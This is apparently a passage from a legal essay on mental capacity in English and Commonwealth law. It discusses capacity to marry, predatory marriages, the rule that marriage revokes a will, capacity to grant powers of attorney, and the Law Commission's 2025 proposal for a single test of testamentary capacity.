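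Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity to marry* calls the result artificial. If EKK lacks the capacity to decide whom she sees, social workers may control her contact with her fiancé and could stop her from reaching the register office, so they would be judging him anyway. Courts can also make forced marriage protection orders for people who have capacity to marry and say they want to.

The criticism is fair, but there is still a reason to keep the decisions separate. An order about contact with one man leaves EKK free to marry someone else, while a finding that she does not understand marriage would stop her from marrying anyone.

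### DMM's will and his wedding

DMM, a retired insurance broker in his mid-eighties with Alzheimer's disease, wanted to marry SD, his partner of about 20 years. One of his three daughters, EJ, went to court to stop him. Judge Marston (2017) set out what was at stake in *DMM, Re (Alzheimer's : power of attorney)*.

DMM had a house worth £1.5 million to £1.6 million, about £125,000 in cash and pictures worth about £40,000. His 2013 will left SD £300,000, two-thirds of his pension and the right to live in his house for two years, with the rest shared between his daughters. Marrying SD would revoke the will, and she would receive between £950,000 and £990,000 under the intestacy rules. Leaving aside tax and the pension, the daughters' combined share would fall from about £1.4 million to about £750,000.

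In November 2016 SD took DMM to a psychiatrist, who concluded that he could marry but could not replace his existing power of attorney, which appointed EJ. EJ lodged an objection at the register office and commissioned her own report from Mr Farmer, an independent capacity assessor. When Farmer asked how the marriage would affect his will, DMM could not recall what the will said or what his estate was worth, and he did not retain the explanation. Farmer concluded that DMM could neither marry nor make a will. A judge then temporarily blocked the wedding.

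SD's barrister argued that DMM did not need to understand any of this, because most people marry without analysing what will happen to their estate. The barrister said that requiring it of DMM would set a higher test for him than for his bride.

Marston accepted part of the argument. He thought nobody should have to work out how a divorce might affect their finances, because too much of that is hypothetical. But the wedding was certain to revoke the will, and the Mental Capacity Act 2005 counts even reasonably foreseeable consequences as relevant information. DMM therefore had to be able to understand, retain, use and weigh the fact that his will would no longer be valid, though he did not have to know who would inherit without it.

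This ruling is compatible with Munby's refusal to consider the particular spouse, since a wedding revokes a will whoever the spouse is. But the ruling affects only people who have made a will, so a bride and groom may have to understand different things. It required DMM to understand that his will would end, but not that SD would receive about three times as much cash and property, which was the main reason for the dispute.

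In *DMM, Re (Alzheimer's : marriage : power of attorney)*, Marston (2017) accepted EJ's legal argument but decided the case against EJ, finding in October that DMM had capacity to marry. Marston relied on evidence from Hugh Series, a psychiatrist instructed by both sides, who had interviewed DMM for about two hours. The evidence showed DMM knew that the marriage would cancel his will, that he might not be able to make another, and that his children might receive less and SD more.

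Farmer tested for a grasp of the actual financial effects, while Series tested for an understanding of the general result, which was closer to what Marston had required. The same difference explains how DMM could have capacity to marry but perhaps not to make a new will. To make a will, he would have needed a general idea of what he owned and the ability to consider everyone with a claim on it, whereas to marry he needed to keep in mind that the marriage would revoke his existing will.

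DMM could therefore give up a will that he might be unable to replace. The Law Commission explains that if he lacked testamentary capacity after the wedding, the intestacy rules would apply unless the Court of Protection made a will for him.

### Doubts about Re DMM

Judges disagree about whether money is relevant to capacity to marry. In *The London Borough of Southwark v KA*, Parker (2016) thought an expert had expected too much of a man with a learning disability by testing whether he understood the financial consequences of divorce. But she also required an understanding that marriage may have some financial consequences, and Marston relied on that part of her reasoning.

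Mostyn rejected even this requirement in *NB v MI*, holding that a person need not know about the financial consequences of marriage, let alone understand them. The woman had suffered a catastrophic brain injury at the age of six, received a large settlement and married in Pakistan in 2013. One expert thought that she had understood marriage at a very simple level but not its full ramifications. Mostyn agreed instead with a neuropsychologist who had found her able to marry.

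Hayden's judgment of July 2026 simplified the test further. It concerned AC, a 20-year-old with a moderate learning disability, who had gone through an Islamic marriage ceremony in Pakistan. Hayden thought that even an adult with full capacity might struggle to list the duties that normally attach to marriage. What matters is that the person understands that:

- two people are making a formal agreement to join their lives;
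- they want others to recognise their new status; and
- it takes a formal process to enter a marriage or leave it.

Hayden also held that capacity to marry includes capacity to engage in sexual relations, whether or not the couple intend to have any. Mostyn had treated that as a separate question, because a sexless marriage is valid. Hayden replied that choosing a sexless marriage is different from being unable to understand sexual consent, and that this inability would leave a spouse open to abuse.

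Hayden did not discuss *Re DMM* or the effect of marriage on wills. 7BR (2026), the chambers of two barristers in the case, summarises the new test as not requiring an understanding of "detailed legal or financial consequences". Knowing that a will is about to lapse hardly requires that level of detail, so *Re DMM* might still be good law. But Marston sat at a lower tier of the Court of Protection than Hayden, and 39 Essex Chambers' *Stockport MBC v EKK* (2025) notes that Trowell did not refer to *Re DMM* either. For now, an assessor would be wise to explain the effect on the will. Someone who can follow the explanation satisfies *Re DMM* on that point, and the explanation is useful even if the law does not require it.

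The threshold also affects who can be prosecuted for forced marriage, which is an offence in England and Wales. The offence normally involves violence, threats or other coercion, but if the person lacks capacity to marry, anything done to cause them to marry can be enough. Prosecutors charged AC's mother, her grandmother and a family friend on this basis. A higher threshold would expose more families to prosecution for arranging a wedding that the bride or groom wanted, although there have been only one to six forced-marriage prosecutions a year since 2015.

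### Hunt v Worrod and marriages made for money

In a predatory marriage, one person marries another, often someone old or mentally impaired, to get their money. The Ontario Bar Association's *Love and Marriage More like Greed and Marriage* describes *Devore-Thompson v Poulain* (2017), in which a British Columbia court set aside Donna Walker's marriage and two of her wills because she lacked capacity for all three.

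The victim is not always old. Kevin Hunt, a landscaper in Ontario, suffered a serious brain injury in an all-terrain vehicle accident in June 2011 and spent 18 days in a coma. Amirkhani (2018) reports in *Ontario Superior Court Rules on the Capacity to Marry* that he stood to receive a settlement of more than a million dollars. He left hospital on 21 October to live in his two sons' care.

Three days later, the uncle of Hunt's on-and-off girlfriend, Ms Worrod, picked him up outside his home. The pretext was that Hunt needed to price a building job, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *'Predator' Spouse, take note of Hunt v. Worrod*. Law360 Canada's *MARRIAGE* (2018) reports that Hunt's sons traced him to a hotel later that day and learned that he had married Ms Worrod.

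The sons sued on their father's behalf, and in December 2017 the Ontario Superior Court declared the marriage void from the start. The medical witnesses agreed that the injury had impaired the father's judgment and his ability to understand the consequences of his behaviour. He had also decided before the accident not to marry Worrod, according to WestlawNext Canada's *Capacity to Marry*.

Some lawyers want a higher threshold to prevent predatory marriages. In Canadian Lawyer's *Predatory marriages*, the lawyer Wozniak says that the law is "facilitating predatory marriage" and that many clients were reluctant to challenge suspicious marriages because they were so unlikely to win. Wozniak welcomes *Hunt* as one of the first Canadian decisions to endorse a more demanding test. On this reading, both spouses must understand the duties that marriage creates, and the court considers whether they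 can manage themselves and their affairs.

Munby already required the first of these in 2004, but the second would be a much bigger change. EKK could not manage her finances. Neither could the elderly man in *A, B and C v X*, but Hedley J declined to declare him incapable of marrying. If courts made the ability to manage money a condition of marriage, they would bar many people who understand what marriage is and have no predatory partner.

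*Hunt* is also weak evidence that courts need a higher threshold, because Hunt was so severely impaired that he would probably have failed a low one. The delay was a harder problem, since his sons waited six years for a ruling even though they found out about the wedding within hours. Relatives who learn of a marriage only after the person has died would have much less evidence of what that person understood on the wedding day.

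### Changing what marriage does to a will

In England and Wales, a higher threshold for marriage would not necessarily protect the victim's will. It could help relatives who object before the ceremony, as EJ did, but for relatives who find out afterwards, proving incapacity would not restore the will, because even a voidable marriage revokes it. In May 2025 the Law Commission therefore recommended changing the property rule instead, so that marriage and civil partnership would no longer revoke a will.

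The rule was once based on a guess about what testators wanted. *Automatic Revocation*, an article on its history, explains that before the Wills Act 1837 courts treated some wills as subject to an unspoken condition that they would lapse if the testator's circumstances changed. The Law Commission thinks this guess is now often wrong. Many couples live together for years before they marry, and people who remarry late in life often still want their children to inherit, as Edith does. If she still owned her house when she married Tom, he would inherit most or all of her estate under the intestacy rules, and her son and daughter might get nothing.

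Without the rule, a spouse left out of an old will could apply to the court for reasonable financial provision under the Inheritance (Provision for Family and Dependants) Act 1975. Unlike other applicants, spouses do not have to show that they need the money for their maintenance. The Society of Will Writers prefers this to automatic revocation because a judge can consider the length of the relationship and how much the spouse depended on the person who died.

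The law firm Boodle Hatfield objects in *Modernising Wills* (2025) that genuine spouses should not have to sue for a share because of an out-of-date will, and thinks that abolition would fail to address predatory marriage. Abolition would leave gaps. Someone who marries a person with no will would still inherit under the intestacy rules, and someone who takes a spouse's money during the marriage would not need to inherit it. But abolition would protect people who have already chosen their heirs, without preventing anyone from marrying. Under the proposed rule, DMM could have married SD and kept his will. She would still have had her £300,000 and could have asked a court for more, and his daughters would have had much less reason to oppose the wedding.

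*Preventing predatory marriage* (Smout, 2025) explains that a will can already survive a wedding if it states that the testator made it in anticipation of the marriage. In a 2019 case summarised in 39 Essex Chambers' *Mr Adrian Stuart Mundell v (Name 1)*, Mostyn suggested that a man whose capacity to marry was in question should sign a codicil before his wedding. That helps only people who know about the rule and can still make a codicil. Mostyn thought it would be surprising if making a will took less capacity than marrying, but a one-line codicil like Jeanne MacDougall's might take less.

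In 2017 the Law Commission started with a narrower proposal, provisionally suggesting that marriage should not revoke the will of a person who lacked testamentary capacity (Howard Kennedy, *Addressing the issue of predatory marriage*, 2023). This would have protected people who could not make a new will, but families would have had to argue, perhaps years later, about whether the person had capacity on the wedding day. Most respondents to the 2017 consultation wanted to keep the revocation rule. Burges Salmon (2023) attributes the decision to consult again in 2023 largely to an apparent increase in predatory marriages.

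Several Canadian provinces have abolished the rule, including Alberta, British Columbia and, since January 2022, Ontario, where Hunt married. In England and Wales, marriage will continue to revoke an earlier will until an Act of Parliament changing the rule takes effect. The Law Commission has drafted a Bill. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, said in 2025 that the government had a year from the report's publication to respond in full, making the deadline May 2026.

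Abolishing the rule that marriage revokes a will would also mean that people no longer had to understand it, as Marston required DMM to do. People with wills would then need to understand only as much about property as anyone else who marries.

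## Appointing an agent: A, B and C v X (2012) and powers of attorney

Someone who can marry or make a will may still be unable to look after their money. A power of attorney lets them choose someone to do it for them. The person who gives the power is the principal, and English law calls their agent an attorney even if the agent is not a lawyer. *Patients and powers of attorney*, a guide for doctors, explains that an ordinary power ends once the principal can no longer understand what it is, which makes it useless to a person with advancing dementia. Parliament therefore created the enduring power of attorney in 1985 and replaced it in 2007 with the lasting power of attorney. Both continue after the principal loses capacity.

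Many people sign a power of attorney only after their memory has begun to fail. Courts then have to decide whether someone who can no longer run their own affairs can still appoint another person to run them.

### X's marriage, will and money

X, the man in *A, B and C v X* (2012), was highly intelligent and had made a lot of money from a family business. By 2007 he was forgetting things and getting lost, and a relative took over his affairs. His wife of 56 years died in April 2008, and doctors diagnosed him with dementia the next month. That September he made lasting powers of attorney appointing his three children. In July 2010 a woman called Z became his full-time carer, and by October he was saying he wanted to marry her, according to 39 Essex Chambers. The children went to court, and X revoked their powers.

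Mr Justice Hedley thought that the children and Z meant well, but that X had become highly influenced by Z and dependent on her. The children had to prove that X lacked capacity, and Hedley assessed his capacity for each act separately.

A, B and C failed to establish that X lacked capacity to marry. Hedley applied the modest threshold from *Sheffield City Council v E*. X's executive function had declined, but Hedley thought it highly probable that 56 years as a husband had fixed the duties of marriage in his mind.

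Hedley found X's capacity to make a will "quite difficult" to decide. X had made a statement with sensible proposals about who should inherit, but his affairs were complicated and the doctors described a dramatic decline in executive function. Hedley would not declare that X lacked testamentary capacity in general, but warned that X would sometimes lack it, and more often as time went on. He reached the same conclusion about X's capacity to create a new power of attorney. He found revocation of the old powers a much easier question, and held that the children had not shown X had been unable to revoke them.

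They succeeded on the last two matters. Hedley found that X could neither manage his affairs nor conduct the litigation about them.

### Single acts and continuing tasks

Hedley accepted that a "snapshot" at the right moment would have shown X managing his affairs well. That was not enough, because nobody could predict when his affairs would next need attention. If X is confused when his solicitor arrives with a will, the solicitor can come back another day. But if a tenant's boiler fails or a share offer closes on a bad day, X has to deal with it that day.

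So managing money may require no more understanding at any one moment than making a complicated will, but X must be able to rely on that understanding from day to day. Litigation fell in between. It is shorter than managing one's affairs, but a party has to make decisions throughout the case, whereas a person signs a will once.

The difficulty is that almost any continuing task can be divided into single acts. X could probably have paid a gas bill on most mornings, for example. *Fluctuating capacity: the concept of micro- and macro-decisions*, an article for clinicians, describes this using a distinction from a 2019 case about a 64-year-old woman with diabetes and a personality disorder. On that approach, managing diabetes is a macro-decision, and accepting one dose of insulin is a micro-decision within it. A person may be able to make some of the micro-decisions and still be unable to manage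 the whole task.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 does not specify which level a court should look at. An official report quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Fluctuating capacity, the "longitudinal approach" and practical dilemmas* accepts that the Act does not directly address how to assess someone whose capacity comes and goes. 39 Essex Chambers suggested in 2012 that Hedley's distinction might also apply to other continuing matters, such as who lives in a person's house. Hedley returned to the problem in *Cheshire West and Chester Council v PWK* (2019). Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* describes the case, which concerned a young man's capacity to make decisions about his home, care, contacts, internet use, money and car. The Law Society Gazette reports that Mr Justice Cobb later treated *PWK* as the most relevant authority in a case about a woman who had been able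 to make several kinds of decision in June 2023 but soon afterwards could not.

Assessing capacity over the long run can take a decision away from someone on a day when they are able to make it. It can also bring the quality of their decisions into the assessment. CASCAIDr's *A Local Authority v PG & Ors* (2023) summarises the case of a woman who probably lacked capacity at some times and had it at others. The times when she may have lacked it coincided closely with plainly unwise decisions, and to some extent with her being drunk. A judge who looks back over months of such decisions may find it hard to make the distinction the Act requires between bad judgment and incapacity.

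The case for assessing capacity over time is strongest for managing money, where someone has to be ready to act whenever a demand arrives, and weaker for choices that can wait for a day when the person has capacity.

### What X had to do next

Hedley's findings on the will and the power of attorney left X free to sign either document. But Hedley said that a will without medical evidence of capacity from the time of signing might be "seriously open to challenge". A new power without such evidence also risked being refused registration, and an attorney cannot use a lasting power until the Public Guardian, the official who keeps the register, has registered it. (Mental Health Law Online's *A, B and C v X, Y and Z* (2012) points out that Hedley wrote "enduring" but must have meant "lasting", since nobody could make a new enduring power by then.)

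In practice, X needed a doctor to assess him each time he wanted to sign one of these documents, close to the time of signing. The Golden Rule recommends such an assessment, but for X it was close to a requirement, because a court had already found that he would sometimes lack capacity. The assessment would also have to address the specific document he was signing.

39 Essex Chambers notes that the 2005 Act does not expressly provide for such qualified declarations, and defends them as a practical way to protect a person while preserving their freedom. That seems right. Without the qualification, a finding of incapacity would have stopped X from making a will on the many days when he could, and a finding of capacity would have encouraged someone to bring him a document on a bad day.

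X's finances were more urgent. He could not manage his affairs, and he had cancelled the powers that allowed his children to manage them. Unless he validly appointed someone else, the Court of Protection would have to make decisions for him or appoint a deputy, someone it authorises to manage his property.

### Re K: appointing someone to do what you cannot

In the 1980s, the Master of the Court of Protection, then its senior official, refused to register an enduring power of attorney signed by Miss K. Some of her relatives had objected to its registration. The Master found that Miss K had understood the power when she signed it, but refused registration because she was incapable of managing her property at that time. It may seem contradictory that someone who cannot manage their property could authorise another person to manage it, and the Master took that view.

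Mr Justice Hoffmann reversed that decision in *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F* (1988). He held that the validity of the power depended on whether Miss K understood its nature and effect, not on whether she could have done everything it authorised. She owned the property, so she could give an attorney powers over it even if she could not use them herself.

Hoffmann also relied on the purpose of the 1985 Act, which was to let attorneys act for people who had lost capacity. Requiring people to be able to manage their affairs when they made a power would have excluded many of those the Act was meant for, since people often sign after their symptoms have begun. Mrs F, whose case Hoffmann heard with Miss K's, wanted her affairs managed by an attorney she had chosen rather than by the Court of Protection. He could think of no policy reason to deny her wish.

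Edith might be in the same position. She may be unable to compare two unfamiliar care-home contracts or notice that an insurer has charged her twice. But she has known her son all his life, and she may still understand that he is honest and careful with money, and that she wants him to handle such matters for her.

Hoffmann then said how much a principal must understand. Nobody should have to pass an examination on the Act, but it is not enough to realise that "Cousin William" will have power to look after the property. For a general power, the principal should understand that:

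- the attorney will be able to take complete control of their affairs;
- the attorney will in general be able to do anything with their property that they could have done themselves;
- the attorney's authority will continue if they become mentally incapable; and
- if that happens, they will be unable to cancel the power unless a court confirms it.

Miss K had understood this much, so her appeal succeeded. Doctors still use the list in Northern Ireland, which has kept enduring powers of attorney. Judiciary NI (2026) describes a doctor who went through the four points in October 2024 when she assessed a man's capacity to make an enduring power.

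For lasting powers, Mr Justice Poole drew up a longer list, which appears in Mental Health Law Online's *The Public Guardian v RI* (2022). It adds who the attorneys are, when they can act, which assets they can deal with, the limits the 2005 Act puts on them, and the pros and cons. It also includes the principal's ability to revoke the power while they have capacity to do so. *Re K* left out the attorney's identity, which is strange because the principal is deciding whom to trust.

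### Checking that the principal understands

*Re K* goes further than the usual test of capacity, which requires only that a person could have understood an explanation. Hoffmann said that someone should ordinarily explain the four points to the principal, and that the evidence should show the principal *has* understood them.

The rules for lasting powers build this in. A power is valid only if an independent person, the certificate provider, certifies that in their opinion the principal understands its purpose and scope, and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to make the principal sign. LexisNexis' *TA v The Public Guardian* (2024) reports a ruling that the certificate provider must form that opinion, so a signature alone is not enough.

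A certificate provider can be confident about a person's capacity and still be wrong. In *The Public Guardian v RI*, a man with a learning disability had signed a power of attorney in 2009. Community Living's *When power of attorney is invalid* reports that the certificate provider described himself on the form as an executive in a legal firm, with long experience of creating powers and the ability to assess capacity. He did not mention the man's disability. Thirteen years later, Poole found that the man had lacked capacity when he signed, according to Law Journals' *The Public Guardian v RI & ors* (2022). Elliot, the Public Guardian's barrister in the case, notes in *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified* that family members helped start the process that led him to sign.

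### Whether so wide a power needs a higher threshold

A general power covers everything the principal owns, and the principal cannot oversee its use after losing capacity. It seems odd that Jeanne MacDougall had to understand so much to give away one building, when understanding the four points in *Re K* would have been enough for her to put all her buildings under someone else's control. In California, *Greenway* placed powers of attorney in the same demanding category as contracts.

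Australian judges have put the objection most forcefully. In *Szozda v Szozda* (2010), a New South Wales case, Mr Justice Barrett listed what an attorney with general authority might do without asking the principal or telling them afterwards. The attorney could pay the bills, but also sell a treasured stamp collection, stop a grandson's allowance, sell the house or have the dog put down. Barrett thought the principal must therefore be able to consider whether it is in their interests for anyone to have this much control, and whether this particular person is trustworthy and wise enough to have it.

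Two other Australian judgments deal in more detail with what the attorney may do. *Ranclaud v Cabban* (1988) said in passing that the principal should understand "what sort of things" the attorney could do without further reference to them. A Victorian judge adopted that test in *Ghosn v Principle Focus* (2008), which concerned powers signed in Lebanon by a Mr Moussi, the only director of two companies that held property in trust for other people. The judge held that Mr Moussi had to understand that his attorney could transfer control of the companies, even to himself, and sell the properties at whatever price he chose. Mr Moussi did not need to understand every detail of the sales.

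The reply came in a Queensland case about Harvey Marrable, who had opened a bakery with Dulcie Marrable in 1956 and built it into a large business. In December 2020, aged 88, he gave enduring powers of attorney to family members. He revoked them in June 2022 and appointed other people in August. The original attorneys argued that he had to understand his assets and personal circumstances in context, so the more complicated they were, the more he had to understand.

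Martin (2023), in *Lambourne v Marrable*, rejected this for two reasons. Queensland law presumes capacity, and a requirement that grows with the size of a fortune would in effect make the principal prove how much they understood. The argument also left out the duties of Queensland attorneys, who must seek the principal's views and help them take part in decisions as far as practicable, so an attorney there could not have the dog put down without considering the owner's wishes. Martin added that the proposed rule would defeat the purpose of the Act, because a businessman who recognised that his affairs had become too complicated for him could be refused an attorney for that reason.

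That last argument is the strongest, and it applies in England too. If a person cannot manage their money, refusing to accept their choice of attorney means that a court will choose someone to control it for them. The argument is much weaker for a principal who is still coping, because they can keep managing their own money.

The argument from the attorney's duties depends on how well those duties are enforced. In England the Public Guardian keeps the register, receives reports, deals with complaints about attorneys and can send visitors to see the people involved. The National Archives' *Re Public Guardian's Severance Applications* quotes the relevant provisions. Yet the High Court recorded after Jeanne MacDougall's death that her attorneys accepted they had exceeded their authority in some respects, in a case where her son challenged more than £1 million of spending from her accounts.

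American law can increase the risk to the principal. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law for the states to adopt, lets a bank or buyer who accepts a notarised power in good faith rely on it even if it is invalid, unless they actually know of the defect. According to the official comment, in a copy published by the Alaska Bar Association, this puts the risk of invalidity on the principal. The rule addresses the difficulty of getting others to accept powers of attorney, which 63% of respondents to a national survey reported having occasionally and 17% frequently. An agent who misuses the power must restore the value of the property and repay legal costs, but this helps the principal only if the agent still has the money.

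These cases support a threshold that focuses on how broad the power is and who will hold it. Barrett's two questions cover both points, and Poole's list covers most of the same material. Requiring the signer to understand the property in detail would exclude the people who most need an attorney and would do little to expose a dishonest one. *Ghosn* can be explained on narrower grounds. The attorney was about to carry out particular sales, so the signer had to understand the wider transaction, as in *Gibbons v Wright*.

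### Acts that a general power does not cover

The law also limits what an agent may do, even when the principal has handed over everything. Under section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent with authority to do all acts the principal could do may sell land, run bank accounts, trade shares and settle lawsuits. But they need express words in the document before they may:

- create, change or end a trust that operates during the principal's lifetime;
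- make a gift;
- change who will take jointly owned property when one owner dies;
- change the beneficiary of an asset such as a life-insurance policy;
- pass their authority to somebody else;
- give up the principal's right to a survivor's pension; or
- exercise powers that the principal holds on behalf of other people.

States can add the refusal of an inheritance. Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) shows the section in force in one state.

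According to the comment, these acts need express authority because they put the principal's property and estate plan at risk. Their complexity matters little: selling a block of flats may take months and naming a new insurance beneficiary takes one line on a form, yet only the change of beneficiary needs express authority. A sale should bring the principal something of equal value, while a gift brings nothing in return. Changing a beneficiary costs the principal nothing in their lifetime but overrides their choice of who benefits at their death.

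Unless the document says otherwise, the Act caps the amount an agent with express authority to make gifts can give each recipient, and an agent who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant cannot use that authority to benefit themselves or anyone they are legally bound to support. If Edith lived in Utah and gave a neighbour a general power, he could sell her house for a fair price but could not give it away. Even a clause allowing gifts would not let him give the house to himself unless the document specifically allowed it.

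English law is stricter about gifts. Section 12 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets an attorney give presents on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, to people connected with the principal, including the attorney, and give to charities the principal supported or might have been expected to support. The value must be reasonable given the size of the estate. The principal can narrow this authority but cannot widen it, so an attorney who wants to make a larger gift has to ask the Court of Protection. *Re W (Enduring Power of Attorney)* (2000) applied a similar limit to enduring powers and held that gifts to reduce inheritance tax exceeded it. The judge said the attorney ought to have known the law, since the form she signed mentioned the limit.

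England does require express authority for one very serious matter. Under section 11 of the 2005 Act, an attorney for health decisions can refuse life-sustaining treatment for the principal only if the document expressly says so.

An English attorney cannot make a will for the principal, and only the Court of Protection can do so. In New Zealand, a court can authorise the attorney to do it. In *KN v TN* (Blair, 2020), a woman who had held her brother's enduring power since 2007 applied to make a will for him. The court had to consider both whether he was mentally incapable under the statute and whether he lacked testamentary capacity, so a finding that he could not manage his property would not have been enough.

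Under section 27 of the 2005 Act, nobody, including an attorney, deputy or judge, may consent on another person's behalf to marriage, civil partnership, sexual relations or the adoption of a child. Section 29 also prohibits voting on another person's behalf.

| What the act requires | Examples | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| General authority | Paying bills, running bank accounts, selling property for value | Uniform Power of Attorney Act, sections 201 and 203 to 208 |
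| Authority within fixed limits | Birthday presents and charitable gifts of reasonable value | Mental Capacity Act 2005, section 12 |
| Express words in the document | Making gifts, changing a beneficiary or creating a trust; refusing life-sustaining treatment | Uniform Power of Attorney Act, section 201; Mental Capacity Act 2005, section 11 |
| A court's decision or approval | Larger gifts by an English attorney; a will for someone who lacks testamentary capacity | Mental Capacity Act 2005, sections 12, 18 and 23 |
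| The person's own decision | Marriage, sexual relations, voting | Mental Capacity Act 2005, sections 27 and 29 |

This order does not match the order of the capacity thresholds. An owner needs a good deal of understanding to sell a block of flats in person, but an attorney can sell it under a general power. Marriage requires very little understanding, yet no attorney or court can consent to it for anyone. If Edith cannot understand the sale of her house, her attorney can sell it and she still receives the price. If a court decides that she cannot understand marriage, she cannot marry at all, which is another reason to keep the threshold for marriage low.

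## Proposals to replace the separate tests: the Law Commission (2025) and the UN disability convention

England and Wales have two tests of capacity for wills. Judges apply *Banks v Goodfellow* when deciding after a testator's death whether the will is valid, while the Court of Protection applies the Mental Capacity Act 2005 to living people. In May 2025 the Law Commission recommended using the Act for both. The United Nations committee on disability rights goes much further and rejects any rule that makes a person's legal powers depend on their mental ability.

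### How England came to have two tests for wills

Before the Court of Protection makes a will for someone, it must find that they lack capacity under the 2005 Act. Parliament did not change the rules for people who make their own wills. Some judges at first thought the Act had replaced the 1870 test, but the Law Commission reports that all recent judgments about the wills of people who have died apply the older test. The tests differ in four main ways.

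| | *Banks v Goodfellow* | Mental Capacity Act 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | After the testator's death | While the person is alive |
| Starting point | Whoever relies on the will must prove capacity, but a properly signed and rational will puts the challenger to work first | The law presumes capacity |
| Consequences the person must be able to understand | The immediate effects of the will | The reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice, including making no will |
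| Illness that changes the person's feelings | Can invalidate the will if it shapes the gifts | Matters only if it stops the person understanding, retaining, using or weighing the information, or communicating a decision |

In *The Law Commissioner's Update To The Wills Act 1837*, a solicitor's account of the report, Wilson lists the presumption of capacity among the main differences. The presumption probably matters least of these, because judges usually decide on the evidence as a whole.

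The other two differences could change a result. Suppose Edith leaves her house to her daughter and her savings to her son. Under the 1870 test, she must be able to understand who gets what. Under the Act, an assessor might also ask whether she can foresee that her son will contest the will. But if dementia has made her dislike her son, the 1870 test is harder to pass. She might understand and weigh everything relevant and still fail because her illness has shaped the gifts.

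This can leave someone unable to make a particular will, either personally or through the court. If the Court of Protection finds that Edith has capacity under the Act, it cannot make a will for her. But if she then signs one that cuts out her son, a judge applying the 1870 test might refuse to uphold it. Conversely, the court could take over a decision that a judge would have upheld after her death.

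### The Law Commission's recommendation

The Law Commission sees no logical reason for two tests and thinks that whether someone has capacity to make a will should not depend on who asks or when they ask. With a single test, doctors who assess capacity for many kinds of decision would have only one to learn, and developments in the general law of capacity would also apply to wills. The Commission expects the change to affect results only for testators at the margins of capacity, and not to raise or lower the standard overall.

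The Law Commission's draft Bill adopts the definition and presumption of capacity in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. It also puts the rule in *Parker v Felgate* into statute, so a testator who gave instructions while they had capacity could still sign the will after losing it.

A code of practice would replace the Golden Rule. Anyone who prepares a will or assesses capacity as a professional or for payment would have to take it into account. It would not bind a relative who helps with a homemade will without payment. The Law Commission wants the code to explain the test, the point at which the testator must have capacity, and how to help someone reach the threshold. The law firm Withers adds that it would cover instructions to assessors and record-keeping. This guidance could have helped Jeanne MacDougall's solicitor, who sent a doctor to assess her without explaining the legal test, and the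 tax adviser who drafted Dr Leonard's will.

Even if Parliament passed the Bill now, courts would still apply the 1870 test for decades, because the new capacity rule would cover only wills made more than two months later. Disputes over older wills can arise long after signing, as in the 2026 case over a will Michael Gwilliam signed in 2014. The Law Commission's *Wills Law Reform* (2025), an assessment of the Bill's likely effects, estimates that just over 370,000 people a year die with a will. It predicts more litigation over the requirements for capacity, but also fewer disputes because of better evidence. It quantifies neither effect, so it is unclear which would be larger.

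### The case for keeping the 1870 test

The Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, calls the proposal misconceived in *Making a Will* (2017), its reply to the first consultation. It argues that there is no confusion to clear up, because the Act plainly does not govern wills that people make for themselves. The Gazette's *The Law Commission publishes recommendations to reform the law of wills* disagrees, describing confusion over the two tests as a consistent theme in most capacity cases since the Act. The Law Commission's own view is closer to the Bar Council's: the courts have now largely settled the point. On that account, the difference between the tests is a better argument for reform than uncertainty about which one applies.

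The Bar Council mainly objects that the Act serves a different purpose. The Act encourages living people to decide for themselves, whereas a judge looking back at a will must rule on whether the person had capacity. In *Sharp v Adam*, a team of professionals took great care to help a severely disabled man make a will, but a court later found that he had lacked capacity. The Society of Legal Scholars also points out that the Act was designed for managing living people's affairs, and considers the 1870 test well understood. The Law Society's *Reform of the law on making a will* supports the change.

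The Bar Council also points to the Act's rule that nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. It says that applying this rule after death would make a will valid because nobody had helped the testator enough, which is the opposite of what the law should do.

That objection is serious, but the draft Bill partly addresses it by keeping the requirement of knowledge and approval. Edith must therefore have actually understood the content and broad effect of her will. If nobody helped her and she did not understand it, the will would fail even if the court found that she had capacity. A judge could also ask whether help would have worked, much as judges already ask whether a person could have followed an explanation that nobody gave.

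The Bar Council thinks a presumption of capacity after death "may be a mockery". While a person is alive, the presumption protects their right to act, but a dead testator has already exercised that right. The Law Commission replies that the presumption would rarely change the outcome.

The Bar Council doubts that an official code of practice would improve on the guidance professional bodies already publish, and fears that extra steps could stop people making wills in time. It also thinks no code would solve the problem that lawyers lack medical insight, while doctors rarely ask patients about their property or relatives and may not notice that a plausible answer is nonsense, as happened in *MacDougall*.

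### Where the differences between acts would go

The Law Commission wants the code of practice under the 2005 Act to explain the elements of the *Banks* test. The Bar Council finds it contradictory to keep the elements of a test that Parliament has rejected. But the Act and *Banks* can work together, because the Act describes what a person must be able to do with information, and *Banks* describes most of the information a testator needs: what a will does, what they own and who has a claim on them.

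The fourth element fits badly because it concerns the influence of illness, not information. Judges would have to treat it as part of the ability to "use or weigh" information. That may work for a man who leaves a child out of his will because he falsely believes people are persecuting him, since the belief distorts his weighing. It is harder where illness has changed what someone cares about and they reason well from their new feelings. The Law Commission accepts that some of these testators would pass the new test and fail the old one.

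A single test would therefore keep the differences between acts but move them into the list of relevant information. The Court of Protection already uses the same four abilities for marriage and for lasting powers of attorney, but Hayden's list for marriage is shorter than Poole's list for powers of attorney. The Law Commission still describes the capacity needed for a will as higher than the capacity needed to marry.

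The length of the list can decide a case. Dr Series's view of whether Jeanne MacDougall had capacity to make her 2015 gift depended on it. Under a single test, lawyers would argue about what belongs on the list instead of which test applies. That would be the right argument to have, because each item needs a reason, but it would not make borderline cases easier to predict.

The recommendation also covers only wills, so the older tests for contracts and lifetime gifts would remain. *Re Beaney* requires as much understanding to give away one's only valuable asset as to make a will, so if the 2005 Act governed wills, judges would have to decide whether the standard for such gifts had changed too.

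### The government's response so far

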